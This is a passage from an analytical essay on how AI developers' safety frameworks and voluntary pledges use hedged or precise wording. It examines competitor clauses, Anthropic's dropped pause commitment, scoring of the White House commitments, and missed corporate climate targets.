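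A change log that gives reasons makes the two explanations easier to tell apart. If a company writes that it dropped a number because the measurement was unreliable, outsiders can ask what it now measures instead and whether it knew about the problem before the model approached the threshold. Stelling and colleagues contrast the unexplained edits with Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which removed its unilateral commitment to pause but came with a long public explanation. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework includes a log, but it mostly lists what changed, not why, and gives only dates for version 3.0 and earlier.

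### Competitor clauses

Four leading developers have at some point included clauses about their rivals' behaviour in their safety frameworks. These clauses appear in different parts of the frameworks, which affects how much a rival's actions can loosen a developer's commitments.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, measures misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, so a rival's release does not affect whether a model reaches one. Once a model has reached a threshold, though, the company may judge whether the risk is acceptable partly by what other public models can do and how well protected they are. If they are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Similarly, it may treat its security against theft as adequate if it matches that of comparable models.

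Meta put the comparison with other models into the threshold itself. Its earlier framework applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, a worked-out path to a catastrophe. A second model with the same capability would not be unique, so it might never reach the threshold. Meta's 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, largely fixes this. A model now reaches the "high" threshold if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, whether or not other models could too. "Uniquely enable" remains in one of the two tests for the "critical" threshold.

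OpenAI and Anthropic wrote clauses that let them judge whether their safeguards are adequate relative to competitors' practices, according to Stelling and colleagues. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if a rival had a dangerous model and guarded it less well, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk "would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

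#### How the common level can fall

Suppose four developers offer equally capable models, and each one's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. One developer runs short of money, cuts its monitoring and now stops only 80%. The second correctly observes that attackers can already use the weaker model, and concludes that dropping to 80% too would add little risk. The third and fourth reason the same way, and all three drop to 80%. If the first developer then cuts to 60% and the others follow, the share of attempts that succeed on each model will have risen from 5% to 40% without any developer lying or breaking its framework.

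The second developer's reasoning is partly sound. Attackers who can switch freely will choose the weakest model, so much of the damage comes from the first cut. But attackers don't always know which model is weakest, and four poorly guarded models give them more chances than one. The common level is also hard to raise again, because if only the first developer repairs its safeguards, it achieves little while attackers can move to the other three models. Each developer can therefore use its original argument for dropping to 60% to justify staying there.

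Competitor clauses cannot start this process by themselves, since some developer has to weaken its safeguards first, but that developer doesn't need to have a framework. When Stelling and colleagues wrote, Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul pledge nor published a framework, and Mistral had signed but not published. Google DeepMind's text gives the example of a comparison with one other public model, so a single lax developer could be enough to affect its assessment. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI are plausible candidates. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave all three failing grades, although the grades cover much more than safeguards against misuse.

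The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended flexibility by arguing that static thresholds could disadvantage a company whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. This worry is fair, since a developer that holds back a model for six months may lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule that consistently puts careful companies at a disadvantage will probably not last, because those companies will either rewrite it or fall behind.

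The argument is strongest when a rival has already released an equally dangerous model and the company can show that its own would add almost no further danger. It is much weaker when the company only asserts that the two models are comparable. A developer eager to release has a reason to find that a rival's model is just as capable and less well guarded, and Google DeepMind's framework does not require an outsider to check. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may need some way to coordinate, since none of them can maintain the common level of safety alone. Google DeepMind similarly believes that its recommended security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them.

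### The frameworks in force in late 2026

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have replaced the framework versions that SaferAI scored, while OpenAI has kept its April 2025 framework and added a second document. The changes increase discretion in some places and reduce it in others, sometimes within the same framework.

xAI has firmer verbs and a vaguer standard. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". That is much stronger than the "may" of August 2025. But xAI makes the determination, and the figures of one hundred deaths and $1 billion have gone. The text refers to risk tiers and thresholds without giving numbers for them. Law may explain the firmer verb better than a change of heart. xAI (2025) had already published a version in December that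 it described as complying with California's law, and the June text borrows terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

xAI's framework also uses "may" for decisions about models already in use. If xAI determines that leaving a system running would "materially and unjustifiably" increase a risk, it "may temporarily fully shut down" the system. This discretion is strange, because the company would already have concluded that the increase was unjustifiable. The company also "may perform a post-mortem" after an incident. It "will" give the authorities an incident report, but only when the law requires one.

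#### Numbers at Meta

Meta now uses a numerical threshold for cyberattack risk. It starts with a set of simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model reaches a 75% success rate in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" risk and will not deploy it in that setting until Meta has finished harder tests. This default favours caution because Meta cannot benefit from delaying those tests.

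Meta gives an example of a minimum standard for safeguards against biological weapons. On one set of dangerous questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when attackers use typical methods to get round its safeguards. These thresholds are not strict, since a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions under attack and still pass. Meta calls the example illustrative and may change the test. Still, SaferAI had found no company with a measurable standard of this kind, and critics can now argue that 40% is too low, whereas Meta's earlier aim of reducing risk to "moderate levels" included no number to dispute.

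Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous", but the framework's promise to protect model weights is an exception. At the "critical" threshold, Meta will start protocols to prevent tampering and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The corresponding promise at the lower "high" threshold has no such qualifier, so the wording is weaker for the more dangerous model. The impossibility of guaranteeing that a determined state will never steal the weights doesn't explain the difference, because it applies equally to a "high" model. "Commercially practicable" also lets Meta argue that a measure would have worked but cost too much.

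#### Alternatives to the stated safeguard

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework raises the security it recommends for models that reach its misuse thresholds, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. To meet its own condition for accepting the risk, however, the company can either apply the recommended level or "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The recommended level is therefore a strong suggestion, and an outsider who found that the company had fallen short of it could not conclude from this alone that the company had departed from its framework.

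Google DeepMind has kept most of the wording changes it made in 2025. Safety cases still "may be updated", AI progress must still accelerate from unspecified "historical rates", and an "appropriate governance function" still decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The new governance section names no council or officer. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judges the update an improvement overall but calls the governance section "thin". Meta is more specific and requires its Chief AI Officer to approve each deployment.

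Version 3.1 is firmest on releases, which "take place only after" that governance function has approved the remaining risk. Further development is less restricted. A model that has reached a misuse threshold must meet the security condition before development continues, but the company does not first have to show that its safeguards against misuse work.

#### Pausing and outside review

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The competitor clause and Anthropic's ability to revise the policy at any time made that promise less absolute than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the 2026 revision, points out that the policy had always included a warning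 about this.

Since removing the commitment, Anthropic has added a statement that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". Anthropic says it already had this freedom. The statement may reassure employees or investors that a pause is still possible, but it does not require Anthropic to pause. The current policy does cover outside review at greater length, with separate parts on how Anthropic selects reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews contain.

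#### Two documents at OpenAI

OpenAI's April 2025 framework still contains the discretion that SaferAI found in it, including leadership's final say. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the time, approved of its clearer structure but objected that its sections on safeguards generally didn't specify a level of assurance. A promise of safeguards means little if the company doesn't say how sure it must be that they work. A later dispute over the model GPT-5.3-Codex concerned what the framework required.

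The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, was published in May 2026 to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws, and it is the company's official framework under California's law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. If so, some of OpenAI's most demanding promises may appear only in the older document, which it did not write for regulators.

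## Why would a careful company or government choose hedged wording?

People often use vague wording even when they badly want a document to work. When one company agrees to buy another for billions of dollars, the contract usually lets the buyer withdraw if the seller's business suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes, but it rarely defines "material" with a number. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, treat this as a puzzle, because a number is easy to write. One $2.65 billion purchase, for example, required the seller to show earnings of at least $255 million for 2007. Lawyers predicted more precision after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the credit crisis of 2008, but most buyers and sellers kept the vague wording.

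The theories that explain the choice of hedged wording also justify some of the hedges in AI policy. But they assume that a court or a similar body can decide later what the vague words required, and most AI pledges do not provide for one.

### Deciding now or deciding later

Someone has to work out what a duty requires, either in advance or after the event. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of doing this in law. Rules usually cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to settle the details. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people who want to obey must guess what the standard requires, and a judge must then apply it to what they did. Rules also have the advantage that people are more likely to do what the lawmaker wanted if they can find out cheaply what that is.

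Setting a speed limit is worth the effort because millions of drivers rely on it. A detailed rule for testing next year's AI models would guide perhaps a dozen companies and could be out of date before any of them used it. A government may therefore be sensible to save that effort by writing "appropriate testing" into a law, provided it has a regulator who can work out later what was appropriate.

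*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) applies similar reasoning to contracts. A buyer can order a widget that weighs ten pounds or a widget of "merchantable quality". If the parties dispute the weight, the judge only has to decide whose evidence to believe. If they dispute the quality, the judge must also decide what counts as evidence of it, and weight may be one of several indicators, which Scott and Triantis call proxies. The parties choose the proxy themselves when they sign a precise term, using what they know about their own business. A vague term leaves the choice to a court, which has the benefit of hindsight, and nobody pays for that choice unless a dispute arises.

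Precise terms work best when the proxy will stay accurate whatever happens in the meantime, and many measures of AI safety won't. For example, a company might promise that its model will refuse a certain share of a fixed list of dangerous questions. That share might be a good measure at first but a poor one two years later, when attackers have learned to phrase the questions differently. A promise of "state-of-the-art safeguards" would let a judge take the newer phrasings into account. Scott and Triantis add that parties can make later judgement cheaper, for instance by agreeing in advance who must prove what, and that parties who do this should rely more on vague terms.

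### A test score against a judge

Much depends on the judge, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does $50 million of harm on average, and delaying any model costs its developer $5 million.

Under a precise rule, developers delay any model that scores above 70 on a biology test. The test misses 6 of the 20 dangerous models, perhaps because they do badly on exams but give good laboratory advice, and it flags 20 of the 80 safe ones. Under an open standard, developers delay any model that an outside judge decides poses an unacceptable risk. The judge can consider the test score and all other evidence, misjudges one in ten of the safe models and one in ten of the dangerous ones, and charges $1 million per model.

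| Promise | Dangerous models released | Models delayed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay any model that scores above 70 | 6 | 34 | $470 million |
| Delay any model with unacceptable risk; an outside judge decides | 2 | 26 | $330 million |
| Delay any model with unacceptable risk; each developer decides | 20 | 0 | $1,000 million |

The standard saves $140 million after the judge's fees, and it would still save a little if the judge were wrong a fifth of the time.

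In the last row, there is no judge, and most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people, so the developer itself loses only $4 million by releasing one. Since a delay costs $5 million, a developer that cared only about money would call every risk acceptable and release every model. Developers with a conscience would delay some dangerous models against their own financial interest, but the standard would beat the crude test only if they delayed at least 12 of the 20.

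This comparison assumes that developers would still obey the rule without a judge. They might, because anyone who sees a published score of 75 knows that the developer should hold the model back. But a developer that runs the test itself could repeat it until the model scored 69, or train the model to do badly on it, so even the rule needs someone to supervise the test.

#### Judges who make mistakes

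Choi and Triantis argue that a vague term can work better than a precise one, even when a court is less accurate than the proxy the precise term would use, because the cost of suing deters bad claims that the court might wrongly uphold. Suppose a buyer withdraws, claiming a material adverse change, and the seller could win $5 million by suing. The suit costs $2 million, and the court decides correctly 70% of the time. If the seller's business is healthy, it can expect to win $3.5 million on average, so it sues. If its business has collapsed, it can expect only $1.5 million, from the court's mistakes, so it doesn't.

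This works only if the cost is in the right range, between $1.5 million and $3.5 million in this example. The court must also be right more often than chance, and someone must pay before learning the result. A company that interprets its own safety framework may meet none of these conditions. It can judge by its interests instead of the facts, and it pays nothing to rule in its own favour.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

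Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a useful test of the theory because the company replaced a firm promise with looser ones and publicly argued that this was better for safety. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the 2023 promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards but replaced some specific testing requirements with general ones.

By then Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found several breaches that it considered minor. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which it said gave its teams time to do them better. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better. The delay supports adding flexibility, since meeting the deadline would apparently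 have meant worse evaluations, but the missing techniques are a reason only for better tracking.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic now publishes a plan for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The plan includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which are "not hard commitments", and a firm promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

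Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own risk reduction matches theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, and in that case Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". These terms are in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as its latest in December 2026.

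#### The case for the change

In its policy, Anthropic attributes its hedged wording to a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

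Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which he wrote in a personal capacity. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. That could have badly damaged the company and, in his view, brought little public benefit. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

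Anthropic's leaders also saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought that protecting model weights from state-backed thieves by then would have required a pause, possibly for years, or a comparable slowdown. He also doubted that a pause would alarm governments into acting. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after considerable research, it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

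Karnofsky still sees value in firm goals. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks, because staff in many departments knew that the company had publicly declared this goal. He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner may go faster chasing a personal record than a world record.

His account of distorted assessments is persuasive, partly because it is awkward for an employee to admit. But the distortion had two causes. A finding of danger would burden the company, and the company itself made the finding. Version 3 mostly deals with the first cause by reducing that burden. Using an outside assessor would have dealt with the second, and the company could have kept its promise to pause, though an assessor could not have made the promised safeguards achievable.

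Anthropic accepts part of this argument. Its policy says that third parties should probably decide which safety arguments are adequate. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. The reviewers can publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release.

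Some pressure on assessments also remains, because Anthropic still decides when a model is capable enough to trigger the remaining promises to delay. It has revised that threshold twice since February. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if the overall rate of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define. The revisions support the theory that precise proxies work poorly in a new field. They also show that a company can keep rewriting a proxy as its models approach it.

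#### What the critics answer

Critics mostly distrust the company's future judgement. According to Karnofsky, they argue that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, so companies should bind themselves as tightly as possible. He partly agrees, but replies that a promise made in ignorance can bind a company to the wrong action, and that staff who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its letter and neglect its purpose. He also disagrees that Anthropic should have kept the old promise until it needed to invoke the escape clause. He argues that the company would have been working to two incompatible plans, and that a last-minute retreat would have sent a worse signal to rivals.

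Karnofsky also concedes that he does not believe any leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this, so he thinks dropping the promise mainly revealed what was already true. If he is right, the firm wording misled people who relied on it, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression it gave. An honest hedge is better than an absolute promise the company would have broken, but those who relied on the promise are still entitled to feel let down.

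In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. The organisers cited the decision to drop the pause commitment, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes the broader complaint that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. If so, a policy that relies on the company's discretion will produce equally mixed results.

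#### A pause without a promise

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic used its discretion cautiously. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, delayed training of the next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new models, which is a different sacrifice. The delay could grow if the company is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, an open standard that the company itself would judge (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

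The episode supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act carefully without a binding promise. But six weeks is short, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so the episode is weaker evidence about cases where pausing is expensive, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

Competition seems to limit what Anthropic will promise alone. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to advance the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. Amodei rejects a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), a judgment Anthropic would make itself.

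### Less flattering explanations

Lawyers also hedge for advantage. The first question in Thomas's (2023) *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* is whether a vague term would provide a material strategic advantage. If it would, Thomas advises drafters to use one and skip the remaining questions. The second question is whether a precise term would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. The third is whether a precise term might contain errors or loopholes, which was the problem in the test-score example.

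The obvious strategic advantage of hedged wording is avoiding liability. A regulator can more easily show that a company missed a 30-day deadline than that it failed to act "promptly". Companies are unlikely to admit this motive, so the evidence is indirect. The Joint Commitment of September 2026, which had no means of enforcement, contained almost no hedges, while xAI dropped the figures for deaths and damage from its framework after California gave such documents legal weight. Both cases fit the liability explanation, but two cases are weak evidence, and xAI also adopted firmer verbs over the same period.

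A company may also want praise without spending much to earn it. Choi and Triantis explain that a promise helps outsiders identify a good seller only if making it would cost a bad seller more. A warranty does this because the maker of shoddy goods pays for more repairs. If nobody judges whether developers keep a promise of "robust controls", the promise costs a careless developer no more than a careful one, so both can sign and receive the same praise. However, this explains why companies sign unenforceable pledges better than why they hedge them, since an unhedged promise that nobody enforces is just as easy to make and sounds better.

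Vague wording can also help parties reach agreement. Choi and Triantis note that it lets each side "see what it wants to see" and can hide a dispute that would otherwise end the negotiations. Bankers and consultants who get paid when the parties sign have an extra reason to leave such disputes hidden. A government that hosts a summit has a similar incentive, because it gets credit when companies sign and may be out of office when they disagree about what they signed. Asking for precision can also cause suspicion, since a company that asked a government to define "robust" might look as though it planned to do the minimum.

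The Seoul pledge had to be acceptable to companies from several countries, and some probably would not have signed without the words "as appropriate". Hedging for this reason is respectable if very few companies would have signed a more precise text. The need for agreement explains much less of the vague wording in a framework that one company writes for itself.

### Which reasons fit which hedges?

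Uncertainty about methods can justify promising to make an effort, promising to do what is feasible, or setting an open standard. Nobody knows which safeguards will work best against the attacks of 2028, so a promise of "state-of-the-art safeguards" may require more than any list a company could write today. This justification weakens as methods mature, as they already have in encryption.

The same uncertainty does little to justify "may". The economic theory is about duties whose details someone fills in later, but "we may report serious incidents" contains no duty. A company that cannot yet define a serious incident can write "we will report serious incidents" and leave "serious" undefined for now. If it worries that a report would help attackers, it can add an exception for such reports.

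Statements of intention suit research, where people often fail despite honest effort. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal the company set in February 2026 to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined, by January 2027. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but reported that it reached the goal in October. The company judged its own success, but it had set the deadline and the comparison in advance.

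Conditions about rivals make the most sense for actions whose benefit depends on what rivals do. A pause may achieve little if everyone else carries on, but a report on the risks of a company's own models is useful whatever its competitors publish. Anthropic's policy mostly follows this distinction, promising unconditionally to publish Risk Reports but attaching conditions to its promises to delay.

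Its rules for breaches of the policy are harder to defend. If Anthropic confirms a staff member's report of a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" and "may provide public notice". Uncertainty about safety methods cannot explain this "may", because the company would already have investigated and found the breach. Publication might sometimes expose a security weakness or identify the employee who reported the breach, but a narrow exception would cover both cases. Anthropic more likely wanted to keep the choice of whether to tell the public.

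## Are vague promises kept less often than precise ones?

Nobody has shown that AI companies keep vague promises less often than precise ones. This is plausible because a company that can dispute what it promised has less reason to fear being caught breaking the promise. But companies have also missed or dropped some of their most precise promises, and the main study of compliance could score the vague ones only after making them precise.

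### What the White House scores measure

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a phrase from the pledge. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the phrase required. The average score was about 52%. OpenAI got 83%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, got 13%.

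Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17% according to the study's abstract but 23% in its detailed scores. The averages differ because Palantir has full marks for this commitment in the detailed scores but counts as a zero in the lower average. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

All sixteen companies signed nearly the same text, so its wording cannot explain why some scored much higher than others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Scores may vary more when a text is vaguer, but testing that would require comparing these scores with scores on a more precise text.

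The scores also depend heavily on how the scorers interpreted each phrase.

| What the pledge asks for | What the scorers required | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|---|
| "Empowering trust and safety teams" | A named team with adequate resources or authority | 2 of 16 |
| "Advancing AI safety research" | Research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 of 16 |
| Red-teaming that gives attention to a list of risks | Testing that covers every risk on the list | 2 of 16 |
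| Reports on what models can do | Public documentation of the company's main model | 16 of 16 |

The first two phrases come from the same sentence of the pledge and are about equally vague. One scored six times as high as the other, probably in large part because the scorers set an easier test for it. A stricter reader could have demanded research that improved safety, and a more lenient one could have accepted the mere existence of a trust and safety team.

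Wang and colleagues developed these tests partly while scoring, as they found cases on which they disagreed. Two of them scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 76%, compared with about 50% if they had tossed coins. They name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source of the disagreements. This is fairly direct evidence that vague wording can lead careful readers of the same documents to disagree about whether a company has kept its word.

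Some companies also read the commitments more generously than the scorers did. Salesforce cited its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta believed it had shared information about risks by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but the scorers counted only information that went beyond what was public. Meta's reading has some basis, since publishing something does share it with other companies and governments. But the pledge had a separate commitment on public reporting, so the promise to share information would add little if publication were enough.

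#### Silence and inaction

A zero means the scorers found no adequate public evidence. Anthropic, for example, lost the point for limiting access to model weights because its policy described access controls without specifically mentioning weights. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish such evidence, and a company that guards its weights well has a good reason not to describe how. The low average for model weights may therefore reflect what companies publish more than how well they protect their models.

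Other scores are probably too high. Companies averaged 92% for labelling AI-made audio and images, but half of them got their points by default because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also don't measure whether the pledge changed anything. Every company described what its models could do, which it would presumably have done anyway to sell them.

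### The bug-bounty promise

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's products. In the White House pledge, companies promised to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in an existing bounty programme.

A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the bounty programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met this commitment but excluded jailbreaks. Under such a programme, a company would owe nothing to a researcher who reported a prompt that made its model explain how to produce a nerve agent, but it might pay someone who found a way to read another customer's conversations. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety efforts, told Transformer that even a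 bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies".

The word "or" supports his reading. The first option mentions unsafe behaviours, but the second requires only that an existing programme include AI systems, so an ordinary security programme that covers a chatbot's software seems to qualify. The company would then have kept the promise while doing little to find out how models can be dangerous, which was the promise's apparent purpose.

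Wang and colleagues scored the two options as separate indicators, so Adobe got only half marks for adding its AI image generator to an existing programme, even though this appears to satisfy the pledge. The average score for this commitment was 34%. Eight of the sixteen companies had done at least one of the two things, so compliance would be 50% if "or" is taken literally.

A promise to "pay for reports of jailbreaks" would have closed this gap. But naming a risk in the pledge did not guarantee that companies would test for it. Under the same pledge, companies were supposed to give significant attention to whether models can copy themselves, but Transformer reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication.

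### Precise promises that companies missed or dropped

The Seoul pledge gave companies until February 2025 to publish a safety framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to do so, including all three from China. The resulting 60% compliance rate is slightly above the 52% average for the vaguer White House commitments, but the comparison means little because a company could keep the Seoul promise by publishing a weak framework.

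#### Anthropic's next safety level

Anthropic's original framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards at each higher level. In September 2023, when its models were at ASL-2, the company promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, this meant defining both the capabilities that would put a model at ASL-4 and "warning sign evaluations", tests for whether a model was getting close.

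In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. By then its framework included broad capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning-sign tests. Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company had applied the level 3 protections as a precaution, without establishing that the model needed them, so it could have argued that it had not yet reached level 3.

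Anthropic seems to have dropped the promise rather than broken it, about seven months before it would have come due. The word "quietly" is only partly fair, because the company's main page of past versions did not flag the change but a marked-up copy linked from that page did. Still, people who relied on the 2023 promise did not get what it described. Because the promise was precise, a journalist could ask a pointed question and the company had to give a specific answer. A promise to "define further levels as appropriate" would have given the journalist little to ask about.

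#### OpenAI's 20%

In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new team, Superalignment, that would work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited people familiar with the team's work who said the team never received that share. Quartz, summarising the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. The company disbanded the team in May 2024 after both team leaders resigned.

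Even this number was ambiguous. One of the sources said OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year for four years. It also matters which total the percentage refers to. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the promise and 300 a year later. On the slower schedule, it would owe the team 5% of the original total that year, or 5 units, which is less than 2% of the new total. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. That figure alone might fit the slowest reading of the promise, but the repeated refusals make it hard to believe that OpenAI was on schedule.

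Outsiders could not have discovered the shortfall themselves, because only people inside the company could see how it allocated its chips. The number let those people compare the allocation with what was promised. If the promise had been "substantial computing power", they could only have complained that the team had too little, as research teams usually do.

#### Promises that disappear before anyone can test them

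Companies often revise their frameworks, and the revisions mostly loosen them. Zhu traced individual commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and found 306 changes that materially altered an existing commitment. Of these, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Revisions repeatedly removed the numbers from thresholds. Developers' published explanations of their revisions left out 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Language models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the exact percentages are uncertain. When Zhu had other models recode a sample, the main rates changed by a few points, but the direction of the results stayed the same.

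If a company deletes a numerical threshold shortly before a model crosses it, its current framework contains no broken promise. A study that compared vague and precise promises using only current frameworks would therefore overstate how often companies keep the precise ones.

### What happened to corporate climate targets

Researchers have measured this kind of disappearance more fully in climate policy, where many companies' numerical promises have already reached their deadlines. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 firms with targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' environmental data, and kept those that lasted more than three years and covered most of a firm's direct emissions or most of the emissions from the energy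 it bought.

| Outcome | Firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 60.8% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Stopped reporting on it without having met it | 320 | 30.7% |

Finnair is an example of the last group. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the airline's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target when that year arrived. Finnair had by then set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

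Some firms that stopped reporting had replaced their target with a more ambitious one, so they were not all hiding a failure. But Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63% of those whose target was an absolute cut in emissions would have missed it. If the same share applies to all 320 firms that stopped reporting, about 290 of the 1,041 firms, or 28%, missed their target, more than three times the share that reported missing it. Only 15% of the 320 stopped reporting in 2020, so the pandemic is not a good excuse for most of them.

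The media covered only 3 of the 88 reported failures, and in all three cases the firm had acknowledged the failure itself. Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to missed targets from investors, the media or the agencies that rate firms' environmental performance, although firms had gained better media sentiment and ratings when they announced the targets. Shares in two of the three firms in the news, Kraft Heinz and FedEx, fell by about 4% to 6% relative to expectations around the time of the coverage. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a firm may do better to stop mentioning a target than to admit missing it.

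All of these targets had a number and a date, so the study cannot show whether firms would have kept vaguer ones less often. It does show that precise targets can fail to hold firms accountable when nobody has the job of checking them. Firms that received more media coverage on emissions met their targets more often and dropped them less often. The attention may explain this, though such firms may also differ in other ways. Firms in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure dropped their targets more often, perhaps because the added pressure made admitting failure more damaging.

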